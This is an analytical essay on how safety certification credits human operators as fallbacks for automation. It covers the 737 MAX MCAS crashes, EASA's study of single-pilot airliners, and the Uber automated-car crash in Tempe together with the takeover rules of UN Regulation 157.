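The manufacturer takes the pilots' response into account when it chooses a failure's severity class. For example, a fault might make a control surface on the tail push the nose down. If nobody corrects it, the aircraft crashes, so the failure is catastrophic. But if the manufacturer assumes that the pilots will correct it within seconds, leaving them with a harder flight and a smaller safety margin, the failure is only major. The fault is then allowed to happen 10,000 times as often, and one broken part is allowed to cause it, because the rule against single faults no longer applies.

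Under the formula from the first section, if the fault occurs at the full permitted rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour and crashes from it are to stay at 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, pilots can fail to correct it no more than once in 10,000 times. Manufacturers do not have to demonstrate this reliability, and the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify crew error. Instead, a manufacturer checks that the crew will receive an indication of the fault, will recognise it, and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the action as done, which in effect sets the probability of crew failure to zero.

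There is a case for this approach. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but an error rate for pilots would often be a guess that looked like a measurement. Pilots also deal with most of the failures they meet, and a regulator that gave them no credit could hardly approve an airliner that needs a pilot to land it. But the judgement is all or nothing, so an action that pilots might miss one time in twenty can be given the same credit as one they would almost never miss.

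### What MCAS did and how Boeing rated it

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions their housings tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle keeps the aircraft in balance, or "trim". It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but a high reading from one of them was enough to meet the angle-of-attack condition.

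Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A broken sensor could keep giving a high reading, so the cycle could repeat until the pilots moved two cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor. After that, they had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

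Boeing first assessed the hazard of unwanted stabiliser movement by MCAS in a simulator in 2012, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash. MCAS could then move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing tested a movement to that limit and one lasting three seconds, and rated both as major. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds to improve handling near a stall. Pilots tried the larger movement in the simulator and rated it as minor. The high-speed case, in which the limit had hardly changed, was still rated as major, as was the hazard overall.

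The rating depended on four assumptions. Pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure. Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength. Pilots would immediately trim away any extra force on the control column, and they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and these assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

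NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that Boeing's assessment assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, while both the crew that crashed and the crew that had flown the same aircraft the previous evening took about eight. This comparison can mislead, because Boeing's simulator tests did allow for a late response to a single stabiliser movement. In those tests, the stabiliser ran to its limit and beyond before the pilots began to recover, and KNKT reports that they managed with the control column alone.

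Boeing's testers simulated an unwanted MCAS activation by moving the stabiliser directly, which left out the other effects of a broken sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop, with no other alarm to distract them. Even so, at least one Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an activation in the simulator, and considered the result catastrophic, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result.

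### What the crews faced

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because the aircraft was American. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports, compares Boeing's assumptions with what happened on the two accident flights and on the Lion Air flight the evening before that airline's crash.

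On the Lion Air accident flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker began rattling his control column to warn of a stall. The speed and altitude on his display no longer matched the first officer's, and alerts appeared for both disagreements. Before MCAS activated, the crew had also asked air traffic control for their altitude and, later, their speed.

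When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed back, and five seconds later MCAS moved it nose-down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times. The crew countered every push, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

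Boeing had expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency with a memorised procedure that includes using the cutout switches. But the movement stopped whenever the pilots used their trim switches, and started again after a pause. An older function on the 737 also turns the trim wheel automatically in ordinary flight, so a moving wheel was not alarming in itself. Meanwhile, the stick shaker was warning of a stall, which pilots are meant to correct by lowering the nose, the opposite of what the crew needed to do.

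This was another common-cause failure. One bad sensor activated MCAS and also produced the false warnings that made MCAS hard to identify. The NTSB compares this to Air France 447, where ice had a similar effect.

The Ethiopian captain's sensor read 59 degrees higher than the other one. MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and he only partly countered it. He fully countered the second push, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required. That stopped MCAS but also cut off the electric trim while the nose was still heavy, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up movements of the electric trim about half a minute before impact, so somebody had probably switched it back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed again, and the aircraft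 pitched down.

### Crew skill or design

Critics of the pilots and airlines have a serious case. Pilots could stop MCAS with a memorised procedure that used two switches. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. Cox, a former airline pilot quoted by Fortune (2018), asked why one crew could cope and the next could not, and why the airline had not fixed the problem. The Ethiopian crew crashed four months after the FAA had ordered an expanded procedure, which told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was one of the causes but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported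 that Indonesia's investigators also found many errors by Lion Air's pilots and mechanics, alongside faults in the design and its certification.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed, including the one that survived. The surviving crew countered several nose-down pushes before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut off the electric trim, restored it, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it off again. He also had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS in their manuals, so they had to work out what was happening from its effects. The House committee's staff concluded that engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and weak oversight by the FAA had all led to the crashes.

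The NTSB's 2019 report does not settle how well the accident pilots performed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it did not analyse their actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. Even if more skilful crews would have saved both aircraft, that would not justify Boeing's safety analysis. A manufacturer sells to airlines all over the world and does not choose their pilots. If survival depended on an unusually good crew, Boeing gave too much credit to pilot action. Criticism of the crews matters more for what airlines should do, since better training and maintenance could have prevented these accidents even with the flawed design.

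### What the law now requires

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA two years to write new rules for modified versions of existing airliners, such as the MAX. The rules would require manufacturers to assess each significant change using realistic pilot response times. The FAA revised its main rule on system safety in August 2024, and the accompanying guidance addresses Congress's instructions on documenting failures and the time pilots take to react to them.

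That guidance is more demanding than the practice under which MCAS was approved. A manufacturer should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, consider what happens if the crew does the wrong thing or nothing, and change the task or the system if the crew may not respond in time. It should also justify its assumptions, and build in extra caution where it cannot test an important one. But the guidance is not legally binding, and it also lets an analyst assume that the crew will carry out an action if it is recognisable and manageable.

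A stricter provision may not have taken effect. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, the FAA may not certify a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about pilot response times, based on tests, analysis or other technical evidence and on scientific consensus. The ban begins only once the FAA has issued rules following an expert review of pilot-response assumptions, a condition still in the text published in April 2026. The Act requires only the rules that the FAA considers necessary for safety, so if it decided that none were needed, the ban would never begin.

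Congress was firmer about alerts, requiring any new airliner since 27 December 2022 to have an alerting system that separates warnings from less urgent messages and helps the crew decide what to do first. Designs whose makers applied for certification before the Act are exempt. For the 737 MAX family, Congress instead required a set of safety enhancements. Newly built aircraft must have them starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, and no MAX may fly without them starting two years later.

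The Act also ordered the FAA to carry out two of the NTSB's recommendations within a year: to have manufacturers re-examine their assumptions about pilots in other airliners, and to alert foreign regulators. The NTSB had also asked for proven methods of testing such assumptions, and for the certification rules to include them. Congress ordered research on that subject and authorised $7.5 million a year for three years.

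### Evidence that would earn the credit

Test pilots are poor stand-ins for airline crews because they know the aircraft unusually well and are practised at handling faults. The Act requires manufacturers to include airline pilots of varying experience in some evaluations. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA has applied this to the tests that determine what training a new type needs, which must now include pilots from American and foreign airlines. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, acknowledges in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* that industry guidance has lacked detailed criteria for choosing a representative group. Recent practice at flying by hand should be one criterion, since pilots who rarely do it are less precise. A group of only short-haul captains from one well-run airline would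 give too favourable a result.

A test should start with the original fault and simulate everything that follows from it. For MCAS, that would have meant feeding in a false angle of attack at take-off, with the stick shaker and disagreeing instruments that result, and letting the software push the nose down again after each correction. Testers could then see whether pilots found the right procedure among several plausible ones. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) offers a way to list the mistakes a qualified crew might make. Such a list would help testers choose what to simulate, but they would still need to watch crews deal with the fault.

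The pilots also must not know that the fault is coming, since the experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams showed how much surprise can change a pilot's response. Testers could hide the failure in a session that appears to be about something else, such as a new navigation display. These tests are expensive to run because each crew can be surprised this way only once.

An acceptable average response time can still leave some crews too slow to prevent a crash. Suppose an aircraft can tolerate a delay of ten seconds. If twenty crews take six seconds on average but two of them take twelve, one crew in ten would crash. The Daily Herald quoted Clint Balog, who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, as saying that some pilots stay focused under almost any number of warnings. He thought better testing could help account for differences in skill and experience. Manufacturers should therefore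 publish the full distribution of response times, including crews who never found the correct response, and design for the slow crews.

Even a good test can justify only limited credit for pilots' responses. If every crew in a trial succeeds, the true failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below roughly three divided by the number of crews. That limit is 10 percent for 30 crews and 1 percent for 300. Showing that pilots fail less than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 crews, each surprised once. A trial with 300 crews could support a credit of 100, so the fault itself would have to stay below 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour, a hundred times rarer than the limit for a major failure. The design has to provide the rest of the protection. The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, and pushes the nose down only once each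 time the angle of attack rises too high.

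## Europe's study of airliners flown by one pilot

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that two pilots would be awake and in their seats. Aircraft manufacturers have since asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) whether one pilot could operate a large airliner. EASA commissioned a study from a team led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, and the team delivered its final reports in June 2025.

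European rules require two pilots at the controls of any commercial jet, and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. On the longest flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that some can sleep while two fly. One proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, would drop the extra pilots. During the cruise, one pilot would fly while the other slept, in segments of 120 to 150 minutes, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Under the other, called single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly from departure to arrival with no other pilot on board.

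Pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls while the other pilot naps in the seat or uses the lavatory. European guidance allows naps of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. In February 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. The aircraft flew on autopilot alone for about ten minutes, according to Dubois in *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says*. The first proposal would lengthen the periods with one pilot at the controls and plan them into every long flight.

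### How the researchers went about it

*Baseline Risk Assessment Framework* (Roelen, 2023) lists situations that a two-pilot crew handles today, from routine air traffic control calls to engine failures. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines what would change in each of these situations if one pilot were asleep. It draws on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments.

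Manufacturers told the researchers that their new aircraft would monitor the pilot and support handovers, but gave no details of how these systems would work. Zon and Roelen therefore could not estimate how effective the systems would be. They assessed something close to today's cockpit with one pilot rather than two, although no manufacturer proposes such a design.

The experiments were also small. Over ten months, Fischer and colleagues at the German Aerospace Centre found only five crews for the A320 simulator, half the number they wanted. They blamed the 3 a.m. start, the lack of pay and the politics of the subject. EASA was wary of the politics too. According to Ferraiuolo's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025), the agency asked the team to stop updating the project's website in September 2023 and kept them away from public conferences.

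### A fallback that has to be woken

When one pilot falls ill today, the other, in the next seat, can take over at once. If the other pilot is asleep, taking over requires several steps, each of which adds a delay.

An airliner flown by one pilot first needs a way to detect that the pilot is unwell. In a 1971 simulator study of subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot stays upright but stops functioning properly, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen argue that a machine should do as well as those colleagues, but they found none that does. A camera can mistake sunglasses for closed eyes. Software that checks whether the pilot has touched a switch works poorly in the cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but would discover a collapse seven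 or eight minutes late on average, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

The resting pilot must then wake up and get to the cockpit, which can take several minutes. The pilot also has to overcome sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. Earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the team's survey who had felt it in flight estimated that it lasted 17 minutes on average. The returning pilot also needs a briefing, which an unconscious colleague cannot give.

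Waking a second pilot is therefore also a human fallback, but a much slower one than the fallback it would replace. It weakens at least three of the five conditions for a working fallback. Recognition depends on a monitoring system that does not yet exist, the qualified person is available only after a delay, and that person arrives without knowing the flight's current state.

The delay matters less while the flying pilot is well, since one person can usually deal with the first minutes of an emergency. If that pilot has collapsed, the automation must handle the emergency alone. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) concludes that this would require an autopilot more robust than the current industry standard, one that keeps at least its basic functions when systems fail. The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected as soon as its speed readings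 disagreed. The aircraft would also have to avoid other traffic, put out an engine fire and descend after a loss of cabin pressure without human help. Airbus already offers automatic descent and collision avoidance.

A loss of pressure could also incapacitate both pilots at once. At 35,000 feet a person has roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid decompression. Zon and Roelen doubt that the sleeping pilot could wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time.

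### The engine fire in the A320 simulator

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested whether sleep inertia slows a crew down. Ten male pilots who were short of sleep started a simulated flight at six in the morning. Half an hour later, the first officer went to sleep in his seat while the captain flew. Electrodes recorded the first officer's sleep.

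In three crews, the captain learned 67 minutes later that the destination airport had closed, and had to wake his colleague. An engine caught fire three minutes after the news. The other two crews completed the full 150-minute segment and had the same engine fire 40 minutes after the segment ended, when any sleep inertia should have worn off. The table gives the average time from the fire warning to each action.

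| Action | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

Both groups took almost the same time to complete the urgent actions. The interrupted group took longer to clear the warning, mostly because of one crew, but clearing it isn't urgent. Fischer and colleagues concluded that sleep inertia had not slowed the crews in this scenario, although earlier research had led them to expect impairment.

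The experiment compared two crews with three others, so it could have missed a large effect, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. They also measured speed, which sleep inertia usually harms less than accuracy. The woken pilots whose sleep they recorded had been in light sleep. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably have been harder.

The crew's time is also weak evidence about the pilot who had been asleep, because an awake captain was there to do the work. One of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. If that captain had been unconscious, the fallback would have failed. Another captain slowed down after the airport closed to give his colleague time to wake up.

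Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. They were not allowed coffee or snacks, which would have helped, and there was no comparison group of ordinary two-pilot crews, so it is unclear how much of the fatigue came from being alone. But the flying pilot may well need help because he is exhausted, while his helper is groggy.

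The second experiment, in an A350 simulator in Munich, examined decision-making. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes one flight with a passenger whose illness gradually worsened and another with a double hydraulic failure. The "resting" pilot stayed awake outside the simulator, and a researcher brought him back about two minutes after he was called. To simulate sleep inertia, he then had to sit for 15 minutes without acting or joining in decisions. Most crews found that rule hard to follow, and several pilots called it unrealistic, especially when the returning pilot was the captain.

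One pilot flying alone made an error in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. Niedermeier and Buch say they had too few participants to estimate how likely such errors are, but the case shows that a second pilot can catch the other's mistakes even when nobody is ill. Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that could replace this cross-checking in all situations.

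### How often pilots are incapacitated

Roelen and colleagues, citing American research, report that medical problems incapacitate airline pilots up to 0.45 times per million flight hours. Elsewhere the project's reports give the same number per ten million hours, apparently by mistake. The researchers also estimated the hourly probability of sudden and complete incapacitation for each age group. It is between 6 × 10<sup>-8</sup> and 1.04 × 10<sup>-6</sup> for pilots aged 55 to 64, and many times lower for those under 45. The low end of the range is based on deaths from heart and circulatory disease in the general population and the high end on hospital admissions, both adjusted for pilots' better health.

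The survey's 6,300 respondents reported taking control because of a colleague's total incapacitation once every 10,000 flight hours on average, more than 200 times the medical rate. This figure is much too high to use in a safety analysis, because pilots chose whether to answer, some gave extreme figures, and many counted a colleague who had fallen asleep. But a sleeping pilot can't fly the aircraft either, and fatigue was the kind of incapacitation respondents mentioned most. An analysis that counted only heart attacks and strokes would leave out the most likely reason for a lone pilot to stop responding.

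Suppose a fleet flies two million hours a year with one pilot asleep. At a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations of the flying pilot per million hours, the fleet would have about one a year. Keeping crashes from this cause to one in a billion hours, the usual limit for catastrophic failures, would require the fallback to fail no more than about once in 450 incapacitations.

The "1% rule", which the UN's aviation agency recommends for judging pilots' fitness, already assumes that a second pilot reduces the risk from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident records from the 1980s as supporting evidence. In all 51 cases of incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed safely. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all with a single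 pilot aboard. However, the 51 safe landings show only that a second pilot fails less than about 6 percent of the time, so the main evidence for the factor of 1,000 is how rare such airline crashes have been since.

Specialists also disagree about how severe the failure is. Roelen and colleagues classify a failure to detect incapacitation as "major". One of them, Simons (2025), later wrote in a medical journal that a lone pilot's sudden loss of consciousness might be catastrophic, because the pilot might be unable to wake the other one. The permitted failure rate would then be 10,000 times lower. The "major" classification makes sense only if the aircraft can fly safely on its own until someone reaches the controls.

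### What the study concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded that a level of safety equivalent to today's "can currently not be demonstrated" for cruise flight with one pilot at the controls. EASA adopted the finding but noted that it took the current cockpit as its reference and applied within the limits of the research. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck listed significant problems that the industry would have to solve before airliners could fly with one pilot throughout.

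This finding is about evidence, and it doesn't prove that one-pilot cruise is more dangerous or that it can't be made safe enough. Its supporters can take some encouragement from a simulator study that Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA reported in 2017, in which airline pilots dealt with system failures in full and reduced crews. The pilots overcame every failure, even alone, but single pilots had a much heavier workload and rated their safety and performance as worse. Supporters can also argue that a pilot who has slept for two hours will land better, though in the A320 experiment only one of the two first officers who completed their rest was clearly less tired than his captain afterwards.

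Anyone who wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement works, so EASA was right not to approve the change on this evidence. The manufacturers could have strengthened their case by letting the researchers examine their systems.

### Is there a shortage of pilots?

Advocates of smaller crews often say airlines will run out of pilots. In 2025 Boeing forecast that the world's airlines would need 660,000 new pilots over the next 20 years, and CAE, a Canadian company that makes simulators and trains pilots, forecast a need for about 300,000 within 10 years. The European Union's research service also mentions rising demand for pilots on its CORDIS page for a project on automation that would help when a lone pilot falls ill.

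These are forecasts of hiring, much of it to replace retirees. A shortage arises only if too few qualified people apply, and neither company's figure shows that. Both companies also gain when airlines expect to need more aircraft or training.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union in North America, denies that the United States has a pilot shortage. It argues that the country qualifies more pilots than its airlines need, and that airlines that can't fill jobs should look at their pay and working conditions. ALPA has an interest in denying a shortage, because talk of one threatens its members' jobs and the American rule that most new airline pilots need 1,500 hours of experience. The two sides are partly counting different things, because a country can have plenty of licence holders while a small regional airline can't find captains.

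One-pilot cruise would ease a pilot shortage only if regulators allowed two pilots to work flights that now need three or four. Zon and Roelen assumed that limits on duty hours would stay as they are, so they expected no economic benefit. One-pilot cruise would also exclude some pilots, because European rules bar those aged 60 or over from flying commercial passengers without another pilot, and many younger pilots hold medical certificates with the same restriction. Roelen and colleagues call for a new way of assessing medical risk before any such flights begin, as does ALPA's *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025).

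Using fewer pilots could also cut off the supply of captains. First officers learn the job beside more experienced pilots, and pilots in the A320 experiment feared that long periods alone would reduce this learning. On a twelve-hour flight, four pilots working in pairs each spend about six hours at the controls, always with a colleague. If two pilots covered ten of those hours in one-pilot segments, each would spend about five hours alone and only two with the other. On flights with a single pilot throughout, the first officer's job would disappear. Under current European rules, a pilot needs 500 hours in multi-pilot operations to qualify for the licence that airline captains hold, so airlines would have to find another way to train captains.

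Pilots' skills would benefit in one way. Each pilot would land more often, because crews would have two pilots instead of three or four, and the simulator tests of manual flying showed that long-haul pilots badly need the practice. More landings wouldn't teach them how to choose between two poor diversion airports at night, which is the kind of decision a first officer learns to make from a captain.

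Manufacturers and unions both have a stake in crew size. Airbus could sell airlines an aircraft that needs fewer staff. In a 2022 presentation, it called one-pilot cruise "an ambition for long haul flights" and listed aims that included managing incapacitation, reducing workload and preserving the pilot's role. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots' unions and campaigns under the slogan "One Means None", would lose members if crews shrank. The unions' main safety objections nevertheless match what EASA's contractors found.

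### A second pilot on the ground

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck describe two ways a ground operator might replace the second pilot. In one, the operator works with the same pilot throughout the flight, which they consider unrealistic because it saves no labour and makes communication harder. In the other, the operator watches several flights and gives one of them full attention when it needs help.

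Sharing one operator among several flights saves staff, but the operator may be busy when a flight needs help. If one operator covers 20 flights and each needs half an hour of help once every 100 hours, roughly one request in eleven will arrive while the operator is dealing with another. This assumes that the requests come independently. A storm that closes a large airport would produce many requests together, and a much larger share of them would arrive while the operator was busy.

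The operator would also need a secure and reliable data link, and would have to go from boredom to an emergency without warning. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck found that researchers do not yet understand well enough how such sudden changes affect performance. No publication they read specified the operator's training in detail.

NASA tested part of the idea in experiments that Joel Lachter and colleagues published in 2014. Airline crews flew difficult simulated flights either side by side or from separate rooms. The pilots could work apart, but they strongly preferred to sit together, and separated pilots sometimes lost track of what the other was doing. The NASA team then developed displays that show each pilot the other's actions, which may help a ground operator cross-check a healthy pilot. If the pilot has collapsed, the operator must be able to fly the aircraft from the ground or rely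 on it to land itself, as some small aircraft already can.

### What has happened since

After the study, EASA shifted its rule-making to the "smart cockpit". The agency wants manufacturers to develop systems that reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness, and to prove them first in ordinary two-pilot flights. It will consider smaller crews only if the systems make those flights safer. In June 2025, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reported that Airbus's work on automatic taxiing and take-off was still at the research stage and was for two-pilot cockpits.

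EASA's plan could produce much better evidence on detection. With two pilots present, an airline can compare what the monitoring system detects with what the other pilot notices, and count false alarms over thousands of flights without relying on the system for safety. These flights can't test how well a pilot woken from deep sleep takes over alone, because another pilot will always be awake at the controls. Manufacturers would have to test that separately in simulators, at night, with far more than five crews and with the flying pilot unable to help.

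## Drivers inside automated cars: the Tempe crash and the takeover request

People in automated cars do the same two jobs as airline pilots, with far less training. They watch the automation for mistakes and take over when prompted. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the watching can fail. Some newer cars let the driver look away, but they still rely on the driver to respond to a takeover request.

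Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An experimental automated driving system fitted by Uber was controlling the car. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and step in without waiting for an alarm.

### The last 5.6 seconds

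The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor logs and from cameras facing the road and the operator. The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
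| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had only just appeared. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers and trained for them with motorised dummies.

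The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. The car was designed to delay braking for one second in such cases because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless stops. The engineers relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began.

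When the one-second delay ended, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash, not just to make the impact less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began slowing the car gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Uber disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, which makes the results look better, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and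 found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid the crash.

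Uber could have discovered the problem, because a camera recorded every operator's face. But supervisors seldom watched the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. The occasional checks still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. In the autumn of 2017, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The operator then had to enter notes on a touchscreen while watching the road, a job the second person had done on a laptop. Uber's automated-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager.

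People's vigilance declines after about half an hour of monitoring automation, as Bainbridge described. Norman Mackworth had measured this decline by asking people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the rare double step. A separate problem is automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it has nearly always been right. The research reviewed by the NTSB found that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, so improving the automation can make its human monitor less reliable.

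The evidence from Tempe points to complacency. The stream began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the driver's attention had not faded over a long period of monitoring. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

The NTSB described the operator's distraction, watching television at the wheel, as both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency, and I think both descriptions are right. She broke a rule she knew, but managers who were hardly looking found 18 offenders, which suggests that the job itself tempted people to break it, and an employer can predict that. The law put the blame on the operator. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

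After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Such a system improves attention, but even an attentive driver has to judge without a prompt whether the software has detected what she sees.

About nineteen minutes before the crash, while the show was streaming, the log recorded an alert that the automation was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alarm, but the one for Herzberg sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. This suggests a different approach, in which the car alerts the operator early enough to take over.

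### Ten seconds to answer

A Level 3 car relies on the alarm to alert the driver, so the automation has to detect when the driver must take over. The main international rules for such cars are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h.

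A takeover under Regulation 157, which calls the takeover request a "transition demand", normally goes like this:

1. The car asks the driver to take over. The reason may be planned, such as a motorway exit, or unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops.
2. The automation keeps driving while it waits, and within four seconds it has to make the warning stronger.
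3. The driver takes hold of the wheel, and the car hands over control once it has confirmed that he is paying attention, for example by looking at the road. He can also override the system by steering, or by using the pedals while holding the wheel.
4. If he has not responded, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

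After a severe failure of the car or the automation, the manoeuvre may start at once, so the ten seconds are not guaranteed.

The car must also check between requests that the driver is available, which Uber's car had no system to do. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of evidence in the past 30 seconds that the driver is awake, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, it warns him, and after 15 more seconds it issues a takeover request.

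At 130 km/h a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request in that time and the car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it takes another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop, for a total of 19 seconds and 524 metres.

No car can reliably detect every hazard that far ahead. The long-range radar on Uber's Volvo reached 180 metres, which a car covers in five seconds at 130 km/h, so a car with the same radar could not give its driver ten seconds' warning of a lorry stopped round a bend. Regulation 157 therefore requires the automation to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, and to handle failures without endangering anyone. The takeover request is for situations that leave the driver enough time to take over. This follows Bainbridge's advice that people should not have to deal with failures that unfold within seconds.

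### What is on sale

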